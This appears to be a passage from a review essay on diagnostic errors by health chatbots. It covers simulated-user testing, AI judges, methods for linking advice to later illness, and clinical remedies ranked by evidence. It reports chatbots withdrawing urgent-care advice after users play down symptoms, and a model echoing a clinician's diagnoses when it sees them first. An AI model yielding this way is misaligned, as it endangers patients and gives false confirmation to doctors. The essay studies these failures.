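*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp chatbots that health organisations had already deployed. One supports caregivers of children with hearing problems in South Africa, one coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and one screens people in India for a breathing exercise programme. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the users, with personas that local staff had checked against real conversations. Each simulated user exchanged up to ten messages with the chatbot and revealed symptoms gradually.

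The chatbots often recognised an emergency but changed their assessment when the user played it down. A woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less. The chatbot correctly told her to get urgent care, but she replied that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot. It then told her that this "can be normal", although the movements she described did not rule out danger.

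A test that scored only the first reply would have recorded a success. Dropping the advice in a later reply is patient cueing, and it leads to under-triage. Before repairs, the chatbot in Kenya kept to its advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After several rounds of repairs, it did so in all nine, in versions based on both ChatGPT and MedGemma, Google's medical model.

Some of the failures came from the software around the model. One chatbot warned a woman about her blood pressure after childbirth, but the program ended the session when she replied politely. The program also returned users to the main menu after referring them to a clinician, so when one user then mentioned voices telling her to harm her baby, her message went to the menu instead of the chatbot or a person. These are system causes in the clinical sense, and Mittal and colleagues found them only by inspecting the program's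 actions, because the failures look like the model's mistakes in a transcript.

The company that makes the testing tool did most of this work, so independent replication would be valuable. The early Kenyan results are uncertain because the chatbot carried information from one simulated user to the next, and at one point addressed a farmer as a new mother. The set of scenarios also grew between rounds. The repairs were also incomplete. In a South African scenario, a child with an ear infection developed a headache and sensitivity to light, which can mean meningitis. The repaired chatbot refused seven times to say that waiting until morning was safe, but it never recommended anything more urgent than "clinic or pharmacy soon".

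Simulated users also cannot show whether a real person would understand the advice and act on it, and they were a poor substitute for real people in the Oxford trial. Researchers could ask real users straight after the conversation what they plan to do and by when, to check whether they understood the advice, and then contact them a week later to find out whether they followed it.

### Facts from earlier conversations

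An AI judge rated many more of the donated conversations as high-risk when it could see what people had previously told ChatGPT. None of the six evaluations in the table could detect this problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. The company tested it with prompts about self-harm and violence, but not with facts such as an old operation or a drug allergy.

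A test of memory would need at least three versions of the same case. In the first, the user mentions having had abdominal surgery in an earlier conversation and later asks for a weightlifting plan. In the second, nobody mentions surgery. In the third, the user says that their mother had abdominal surgery. A model that uses memory well should change its plan only in the first version. The third version tests whether the model applies a fact to the wrong person, as the chatbot in Kenya did.

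### How far AI judges agree

Most open-ended evaluations rely on AI judges because physicians could not check tens of thousands of criteria for every new model. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) asked five small language models to rate 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges used the scale differently. Gemma3-27B's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the panel's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for factual errors were less than half the average.

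Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa also cite a study by Nasser in which each AI judge was consistent with itself, but the judges barely agreed with one another on absolute scores. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was 0.042.

Two judges can rank replies in the same order of harm and still disagree about which ones are dangerous. Suppose one judge gives three replies harm scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If any score of 0.4 or more counts as dangerous, the first judge flags none of the replies and the second flags all three.

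Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa used the median of five judges, which prevents one extreme judge from determining the result. Their panel flagged 13.4 percent of the answers to MedQA questions. A different panel could still produce a different figure, and one of the five judges, Ministral-14B, had generated the answers.

AI judges do better when they compare replies or check them against a written standard than when they rate harm on an open scale. The same paper cites research in which GPT-4 matched people's preferences between replies more than 80 percent of the time. When HealthBench came out, its AI judge agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The graders in NOHARM and OncoRounds also agreed closely with physicians.

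The choice of judge can still change a checklist score. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system 67.7 on HealthBench Professional, while GPT-5.4 gave the same answers 61.7. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco shortened the answers, Gemini's score fell by 1.9 points and GPT-5.4's rose by 1.1. They estimate that the shorter answers avoided about 4.7 points of length penalty, so GPT-5.4's score for content must have fallen by roughly 3.6 points. Both judges therefore seem to have rated the shorter answers as less complete, although Cruz and Rey-Blanco treat the result as a disagreement about length.

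A rate based on one judge's harm scores is therefore less reliable than a count of missing or harmful actions. The estimate that one in five donated conversations was high-risk depends on where a single judge's scores fell relative to the cutoff.

### Searching records for signs of a missed diagnosis

Hospitals face a similar problem, because they cannot ask clinicians to read every chart. One solution is the record trigger, an automated search for a pattern that often follows a missed diagnosis. Examples are an unplanned hospital admission within two weeks of a visit to a family doctor, or an abnormal test result that nobody followed up. Clinicians then review the charts the search selects, because a match does not prove an error.

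A chatbot provider could search for similar patterns, such as a user returning within days because the same complaint has got worse, mentioning a hospital stay, or uploading a test result that contradicts the earlier advice. The provider would need dated conversations linked to the same account, uploaded files, a record of which model replied, and permission for clinicians to read the flagged conversations.

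Clinicians would also have to read some conversations that the search did not flag. Suppose that a search flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, and clinicians find a missed diagnosis in 150 of them. They then read 1,000 of the other 99,000 and find two. That suggests about 198 missed diagnoses among the unflagged conversations, so the search caught only

150 ÷ (150 + 198) ≈ 43 percent

of the total. (These numbers are invented.) With only two cases in the sample, the estimate would be rough, and the provider would need to review more conversations to make it precise.

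OpenAI already runs automated checks on real health conversations. In June 2026 it reported that the share of health responses flagged for a possible factual error had fallen by 71 percent in two months, but it did not give the share itself. A check for factual errors can also miss a reply that contains no false statements but leaves out the advice to call an ambulance. A trigger could find such omissions because it detects signs that something went wrong afterwards.

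Triggers in chat histories have a serious limitation, though, because they depend on the user coming back. Someone who dies, or who goes to hospital and never mentions it to the chatbot, leaves no sign in the conversation.

### Linking advice to later illness

In Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE), researchers choose a symptom and a dangerous disease that can cause it, such as dizziness and stroke. They then search large sets of records for people whose doctors treated the symptom as harmless and who soon afterwards went to hospital with the disease. The method works even if the patient does not return to the same doctor. Newman-Toker, who led the estimate of serious harms in the US, helped develop SPADE.

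Some of these people would have had a stroke anyway, so researchers compare the number of strokes with the number they would expect. If doctors missed early strokes, stroke admissions should be unusually common in the first days and weeks after the visit and then fall to a steady level. Researchers can also start with stroke patients and check whether visits for dizziness were unusually common shortly before the stroke.

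For a chatbot, researchers could pair burning chest discomfort with heart attacks. In an invented example, a chatbot advises 100,000 people with this complaint to treat it at home. In the next 30 days, 60 of them go to hospital with a heart attack. In later months, the number settles at about 15 every 30 days. The excess is

60 − 15 = 45

or 45 possible missed warnings per 100,000 people. Neither the conversations nor the hospital records alone would reveal it.

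The excess does not prove that 45 replies were wrong. Some people may have had a typical case of reflux and a heart attack that nobody could have predicted, and others may have left out a decisive fact when asked. Clinicians would need to read the conversations to find out which replies were wrong. A useful comparison would be the same calculation for people whom doctors had sent home with the same complaint, provided the two groups were similar in age and health.

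To use SPADE, a provider would need the date of each conversation, the main symptom and the urgency of the advice. It would also need enough identifying information to match users with deaths and hospital admissions, including those at hospitals it has no connection to. Many accounts do not contain a reliable name or date of birth, and several people may share one phone. Users would have to consent, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. An independent body could match the records and return only totals, so that the provider never sees anyone's hospital data.

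Without the provider's help, hospitals could ask patients admitted with a heart attack or stroke whether they had consulted a chatbot in the previous month, and invite them to donate the conversation. Researchers could then see what the patient and the chatbot said before the harm, and turn those conversations into new test cases. They could not calculate an error rate this way, because the sample would leave out everyone who got the same advice and stayed well.

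## Which clinical remedies work, and what they do for language models

Suppose a provider finds that its chatbot often tells people with undiagnosed angina to take an antacid. Clinicians have tried several remedies for such errors: training doctors to think differently, giving them relevant knowledge while they work, bringing in a second reader, and checking on the patient later. Most of these have a counterpart for language models, but researchers have seldom tested the same remedy on both doctors and models.

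### Bias training and forced second thoughts

Researchers dispute whether biases cause diagnostic errors, but if they do, doctors who know the biases should make fewer errors. Some training programmes therefore teach "cognitive forcing strategies". A doctor learns to recognise situations where a bias is likely and to respond with a fixed countermeasure, such as always looking for a second fracture after finding the first.

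In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) tested such training on 191 senior medical students at McMaster University. At the start of a four-week rotation in emergency medicine, 145 of them attended a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing and availability bias, while the other 46 had that time for private study. The exam at the end of the rotation included six cases to test the training. Two had a second diagnosis, such as a dislocated finger alongside a broken bone in the hand, and two had an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one. The last two had only one diagnosis, to catch students who had merely learned to keep searching.

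| What the students did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

All these differences could be due to chance. Both groups reported a second diagnosis more often in the cases that had only one. The students seem to have had trouble reading X-rays and electrocardiograms, a skill that a seminar on bias does not teach.

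The trial has weaknesses. Sherbino and colleagues assigned whole rotations to the seminar by date rather than at random, and the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 20 percentage points. A single seminar is also very little training. One of the researchers, Norman, has long doubted that biases explain most errors.

A reminder during the case does not seem to work better than a seminar weeks before it. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) randomly assigned doctors and students to solve ten cases with or without SLOW, a checklist of four questions: are you sure, what is lacking, what if the opposite is true, and what is the worst case? Those with the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those without it. The checklist group did not take significantly longer, so they may have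 clicked through the questions without thinking about them. About three quarters of the volunteers dropped out, so the result is uncertain. In separate interviews, doctors liked the checklist and felt that it improved their thinking, but given these scores, their approval is poor evidence that it works.

In a randomised trial by Jenkins, mental health professionals trained in debiasing made fewer errors on vignettes about bipolar disorder in children, according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. But knowing about a bias is often not enough to avoid it. In *Raising awareness of cognitive biases during diagnostic reasoning*, van Geene, de Groot and colleagues (2016) let students experience how a distracting detail had misled them, but a similar detail misled them again in the next case. Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concludes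 that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, whereas helping them reorganise their knowledge brings small but consistent benefits.

For a language model, the equivalent is a warning in its instructions. This should be more likely to work than a seminar, because the model receives the warning with every case, but the results are mixed. When Zuo and colleagues warned six models about patients' biases, some became more accurate and others less, and the prompting remedies in the sequential triage study mostly lowered scores. Handler and colleagues' safety prompt reduced premature answers, but it told the models to abstain or escalate when unsure and did not mention bias. Telling a model what to do when it lacks information may therefore work better than naming an error to avoid, although these studies used different models and tasks.

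### Deliberate reflection

Mamede's method, deliberate reflection, makes a doctor test a particular diagnosis against the facts of the case. Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, describe the steps:

1. Read the case and name a diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be present if it were right, but are not.
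5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4. Do the same for any further alternatives.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

In one example, a 48-year-old former smoker has had three sudden attacks of breathlessness during exertion. A student first considers asthma. His wheezing supports this diagnosis, but he has no history of allergy and is old for a first attack. The student would also expect asthma to make him take longer to breathe out, but the case does not mention this. The student then considers chronic lung disease and a blood clot in the lungs in the same way, and still ranks asthma first.

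Mamede's group tested reflection against availability bias in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). They had 36 residents assess six cases and then quickly diagnose eight others, four of which resembled an earlier case but had a different diagnosis. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the similar cases and 2.19 on the other four. Reflecting on the similar cases afterwards raised their score to 2.03. First-year residents did not show the bias, but reflection raised their score too, from 2.03 to 2.31.

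Reflection always came second in this trial, so part of the gain may have come from looking at the case again. Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge a study in which going through a case a second time improved diagnoses as much as the full method did. If that result holds up, the lists may contribute less to the improvement than reviewing the case again does.

In *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) pooled studies of guided reflection and found a moderate benefit of 0.38 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.23 to 0.52. If scores follow a bell curve, an average doctor who reflects would do better than about 65 percent of doctors who do not. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) covers a wider range of aids and reports a smaller effect of 0.20, which would put an average doctor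 using an aid ahead of about 58 percent of doctors without one.

Some trials of reflection found no benefit. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) compared first impressions with a short and a long version of guided reflection in 186 students. A study of almost 400 clinicians by Ilgen and colleagues also found no effect. Mamede and Schmidt object that Ilgen's participants had to list three diagnoses at the start, which left them little room to form new ideas from the facts. They may be right, but a remedy that depends on such details will be hard to use on a busy ward. Most of the favourable research comes from Mamede and Schmidt's own group.

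The doctor's knowledge seems to determine whether reflection helps. In one experiment, reflection improved residents' accuracy on complex cases by more than 35 percent and made no difference on simple ones. Students gained on simple cases but did worse on complex ones, probably because they did not know enough to judge the alternatives. Reflection is also hard to turn into a habit. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* that an earlier attempt to teach it through experts' worked examples had failed.

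A language model can go through the six steps of Mamede's method in seconds, and it usually has the necessary knowledge of the diseases. The closest test of the method is Feng and colleagues' review by a second call to the model, which made early answers from Qwen3.8-27B only slightly less common. That review did not require a list of contrary findings, so it is weak evidence about Mamede's method.

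Step 4 would need a change before a chatbot could use it. Mamede and Schmidt note that researchers have tried the method only on vignettes that contain all the necessary information. If a vignette doesn't mention a finding, the patient usually doesn't have it, but a chatbot user may have left it out. The man with the burning chest discomfort said nothing about exertion, and a model that treated this as evidence against angina would make its first error worse. The model should instead ask about each missing finding, such as whether the discomfort comes on when he climbs stairs.

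Researchers could test the method by giving a model the same cases under three conditions: answer once, answer and then look again, or answer and then go through Mamede's steps. Comparing the last two would show whether the steps add anything to a second look.

### Checklists and structured questioning

AHRQ, the US government agency that runs PSNet, divides diagnostic checklists into two types. Process checklists consist of general questions, such as "what else can it be?" Content checklists give information about the specific problem, such as the features to check on an electrocardiogram or the diseases that can cause a particular symptom.

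Most studies of process checklists found no significant effect. Content checklists did better, but the evidence is thin and the effects are often small. Sibbald and colleagues found in several studies that a content checklist reduced errors in reading electrocardiograms, but they found no significant benefit when they later compared it directly with a process checklist. In a study by Shimizu and colleagues, a list of possible diagnoses helped medical students with difficult cases, while a general debiasing checklist did not. Both checklists lowered accuracy on easy cases.

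Training can supply the same kind of knowledge in advance. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues randomly assigned 91 residents in Brazil to practise comparing either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. They later showed the residents a case of one disease, followed by cases of similar diseases. The training protected residents from availability bias without mentioning bias. Those who had not practised on that group of diseases were twice as likely to wrongly repeat the earlier diagnosis, and their accuracy was 40 percent lower.

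Language models show a similar contrast between process and content remedies. In Feng and colleagues' study, a reference work on similar diseases prevented far more early answers than a general review did, except in Claude Opus 4.8. With these results, premature closure nearly passes the remedy test. However, the clinical trials measured whether diagnoses were correct, not whether they came too early, so they do not show that the checklists made doctors wait for enough evidence.

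An instruction to be thorough works like a process checklist for what a reply should contain. Wu and colleagues gave the models in NOHARM a prompt that asked for complete recommendations. The prompt improved the scores of general models but lowered those of clinical tools that search medical literature. Wu and colleagues suggest that the tools' developers had already written careful instructions, which the extra prompt may have interfered with. Providers should therefore test such a prompt on their own product before adopting it.

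The obvious remedy for missing information is to ask a fixed set of questions. The best evidence that this works for models comes from SymptomAI, where the versions that interviewed the user were more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Standard questions did about as well as the model's own questions, so a developer may not need a perfect list. Developers could also train a model to ask for missing facts, for instance by giving it credit for naming one, as the legal test in *Thomson* does.

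It is less clear whether fixed questions help doctors. One item on the debiasing checklist in Shimizu's study was "Did I obtain a complete medical history?" Participants were reading vignettes and could not obtain more history, so the item had little chance to help. A fair trial would let doctors question actors playing patients, as Weiner's team did, and give half the doctors a list of questions. Until someone runs such a trial, the "never asked for" category does not pass the remedy test.

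### Second readers

A second reader may notice what the first one missed. Wu and colleagues cite research in which pooling several people's judgement improved clinicians' performance. Pooling the judgement of several language models is cheap. In 2024 Ke and colleagues simulated conversations between several models to try to reduce bias in clinical decisions. Those models were much weaker than the models of 2026, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

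In a newer study, Wu and colleagues tested three kinds of model team on NOHARM's consultation cases. In self-review, a model revises its own answer. In a chain, a second model revises the first one's answer. In an ensemble, several models answer independently and a final model combines their answers. The teams used then-leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Teams of models did better than the best single model only when a strong model did the final review, and a poorly ordered team could do worse. Having a different model review an answer raised the score by an average of 2.6 percentage points more than having the same model review it, probably because different models make partly different mistakes. The choice of final reviewer mattered more, so a provider that already uses the strongest model should not expect much from having a weaker one correct it.

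A second reader also needs the right information. When Zuo and colleagues had another model read a conversation with a biased patient, the patient's slanted account was still a problem.

### A trial with 101 physicians

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model helps doctors. They recruited 101 US physicians in general fields such as internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two with ordinary reference material, two with a chat window for GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The researchers varied the order of these conditions, and the benchmark's AI grader scored all 606 plans.

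The physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI. Since every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians cannot explain the result. Those who used AI did better still, but this comparison is weaker because the physicians chose when to use it.

Many of the physicians made little use of GPT-5.4. Only 72 of the 101 sent it a message, and they sent an average of 1.8 in the cases where they did. They often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. Even with AI, they scored lower than the leading models did alone. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the model did.

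This trial supports second reading as a remedy for omissions, but the gap between doctors and models may be smaller than the scores indicate. A physician might arrange counselling or follow-up without writing it down, and scoring lists that start from models' suggestions may favour plans that resemble a model's answer. The trial measured written plans, not what happened to patients.

### Do the doctor and the model make the same mistakes?

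A second reader helps only if it is right in some of the cases where the first is wrong. The audit that Amoei and colleagues propose lets a hospital measure this before it adopts a model, by comparing separate judgements of the same case files with a reference answer. Their invented example of 1,000 cases breaks down as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
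| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If the clinician's and the model's errors were independent, both would be wrong in

0.095 × 0.075 ≈ 0.0071

or 0.71 percent of cases, which is about 7 in 1,000. In the example, both are wrong in 15, or 1.5 percent. This is 2.1 times as many as independence predicts, so some cases must be hard for both.

However, the overlap only modestly reduces the value of the second reading, because the model could still catch most of the clinician's mistakes. It is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong (84 percent), compared with about 88 (93 percent) if their errors were independent.

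Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the rate of shared errors exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. In the example, that limit is about 0.86 percent. The true rate plausibly lies between 0.9 and 2.5 percent. That whole range is above the limit, so the model fails. If the range included the limit, the hospital would have to judge more cases or restrict the model's use.

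The rule requires a very large sample. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 percent of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts judge that many cases. A hospital would learn more from counting how many of its doctors' errors the model catches, with a separate count for dangerous illnesses, than from applying a strict limit on the ratio. Amoei and colleagues do recommend a tighter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

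Two findings support measuring how much errors overlap instead of assuming they are independent. Amoei and colleagues cite an experiment from the 1980s in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. In a million tests of each, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In breast screening, tumours that are hard for radiologists to find are also hard for AI to find.

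The audit can miss errors caused by missing information, because the clinician and the model work from the same file. If the file does not mention that a man's discomfort comes on when he climbs stairs, both may diagnose reflux, and a reference answer based on that file may also be reflux. To catch such errors, the clinician and the model would each have to question the patient separately, and the reference answer would have to come from later tests.

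### When doctors review a model's advice

Developers and health agencies often rely on a doctor to catch a model's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, weakens this protection. Training does not remove this bias. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), which Amoei and colleagues cite, incorrect recommendations lowered trained physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points.

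The loss does not mean that AI advice does more harm than good, because doctors also receive correct advice. Amoei and colleagues' example can show the trade-off. In 60 cases, only the model was wrong. If seeing its answer lowered the doctors' accuracy in those cases by 16 points, it would cause about 10 new errors:

60 × 0.16 ≈ 10

In 80 cases, only the clinician was wrong. The doctors would make up for the new errors if they accepted the model's correct advice in 10 of these cases, or one in eight. This comparison counts all errors equally, but a few dangerous new errors could outweigh the correction of many harmless ones. Still, a hospital should measure how often its doctors accept both good and bad advice, since the physicians in Wu and colleagues' study often ignored good advice.

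Doctors can also influence the model. In a later analysis of 58 cases from a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), also cited by Amoei and colleagues, the model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48 percent of cases when it answered second. When it answered first, without having seen the list, it named them all in only 3 percent.

The repetition was not always an error, since a model has good reason to repeat a doctor's list when the list is sensible. But it makes the model's agreement much weaker evidence that the doctor is right. As with patient cueing, the model can repeat someone's opinion and appear to offer a second one. The analysis was small, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

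Both findings support having the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and having the model answer without seeing the doctor's. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to another clinician who has seen neither answer. This is practical for serious decisions but would take too much time for every minor difference.

Even a careful procedure does not guarantee that a doctor and a model together will do better than the stronger of the two alone. Amoei and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which such teams did not reliably outperform their stronger member.

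People can apply part of this procedure at home. The man with the chest discomfort would get a more independent answer by describing his symptoms afresh to a second chatbot than by pasting in the first one's reply about reflux and asking whether it is right.

### Follow-up and feedback

Follow-up can catch an error while there is still time to correct it. A doctor may arrange a second visit, or a hospital may send an alert when nobody has acted on a test result. *Patient safety strategies targeted at diagnostic errors* (2013), a systematic review, reports that diagnostic errors fell in 11 of 14 randomised trials. The evidence seemed strongest for technical systems, such as text-message alerts, and for specific changes, such as adapting test equipment. The trials tested very different measures, though, so the total does not show that follow-up itself works. They also did not report on harms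 or costs.

Feedback on results can help doctors learn for the next patient. Prakash and colleagues found immediate feedback promising, but the studies had too many methodological problems to estimate its effect. A deployed model does not usually learn from a single conversation, so its developer has to collect the errors and correct them in an update.

A chatbot could message the man two days later to ask whether the discomfort has come on at rest. Unlike a record trigger, this would not depend on him returning to the chatbot. In an invented example, 1,000 people are advised to wait, 20 get worse, and 5 of those 20 return on their own. If 60 percent of the other 15 answered a message, the provider would learn of 9 more cases. Someone who has gone to hospital may not answer, so the provider should not treat silence as recovery.

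It is unclear which health chatbots, if any, contact their users again in this way. Neither the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health nor Mittal and colleagues' tests of three WhatsApp chatbots included a planned second contact. Some users will report what a doctor found. About 9 percent of SymptomAI's participants did, although many of the others may never have seen a doctor.

In a trial, users advised to wait could be randomly assigned to get either a message after two days or no message. The main outcome should be how soon people with a dangerous illness get care, because a message could also cause needless visits or reassure someone who should already have gone to hospital.

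### Ranking the remedies

The ranking below gives most weight to evidence that a remedy improves AI advice. Deliberate reflection would rank higher on clinical evidence alone, since it has been tested in more trials than most of the others. Structured questioning comes first because researchers tested it in a randomized experiment with people who had real symptoms. Bias warnings come last, below planned follow-up, because they did poorly in tests on both doctors and models, while follow-up for chatbots has not yet been tested in a trial.

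| Rank | Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence in clinicians | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Structured questioning | Missing information that nobody asked for | Unclear, because vignettes supply the history | More accurate diagnoses with real users |
| 2 | Knowledge about the case at hand | Premature closure, availability bias | Some benefit in difficult cases; protected residents in one experiment | Far fewer early answers from most models in a trial of 200 cases |
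| 3 | A second reader | Omission | AI help improved physicians' written plans | Teams help if a strong model does the final review |
| 4 | Deliberate reflection | Salient distracting findings, availability bias | Moderate average benefit, but several trials found none | A simpler review helped slightly |
| 5 | A doctor's review of AI advice | Commission, repeated errors | Wrong advice lowers doctors' accuracy, even after training | A model that sees the doctor's answer often repeats it |
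| 6 | Planned follow-up | Under-triage, missing safety-netting | Promising, but trials tested many different measures | Needs a trial |
| 7 | Bias training or warnings | Anchoring, search satisficing | Mostly no effect | Mixed, with lower accuracy in some models |
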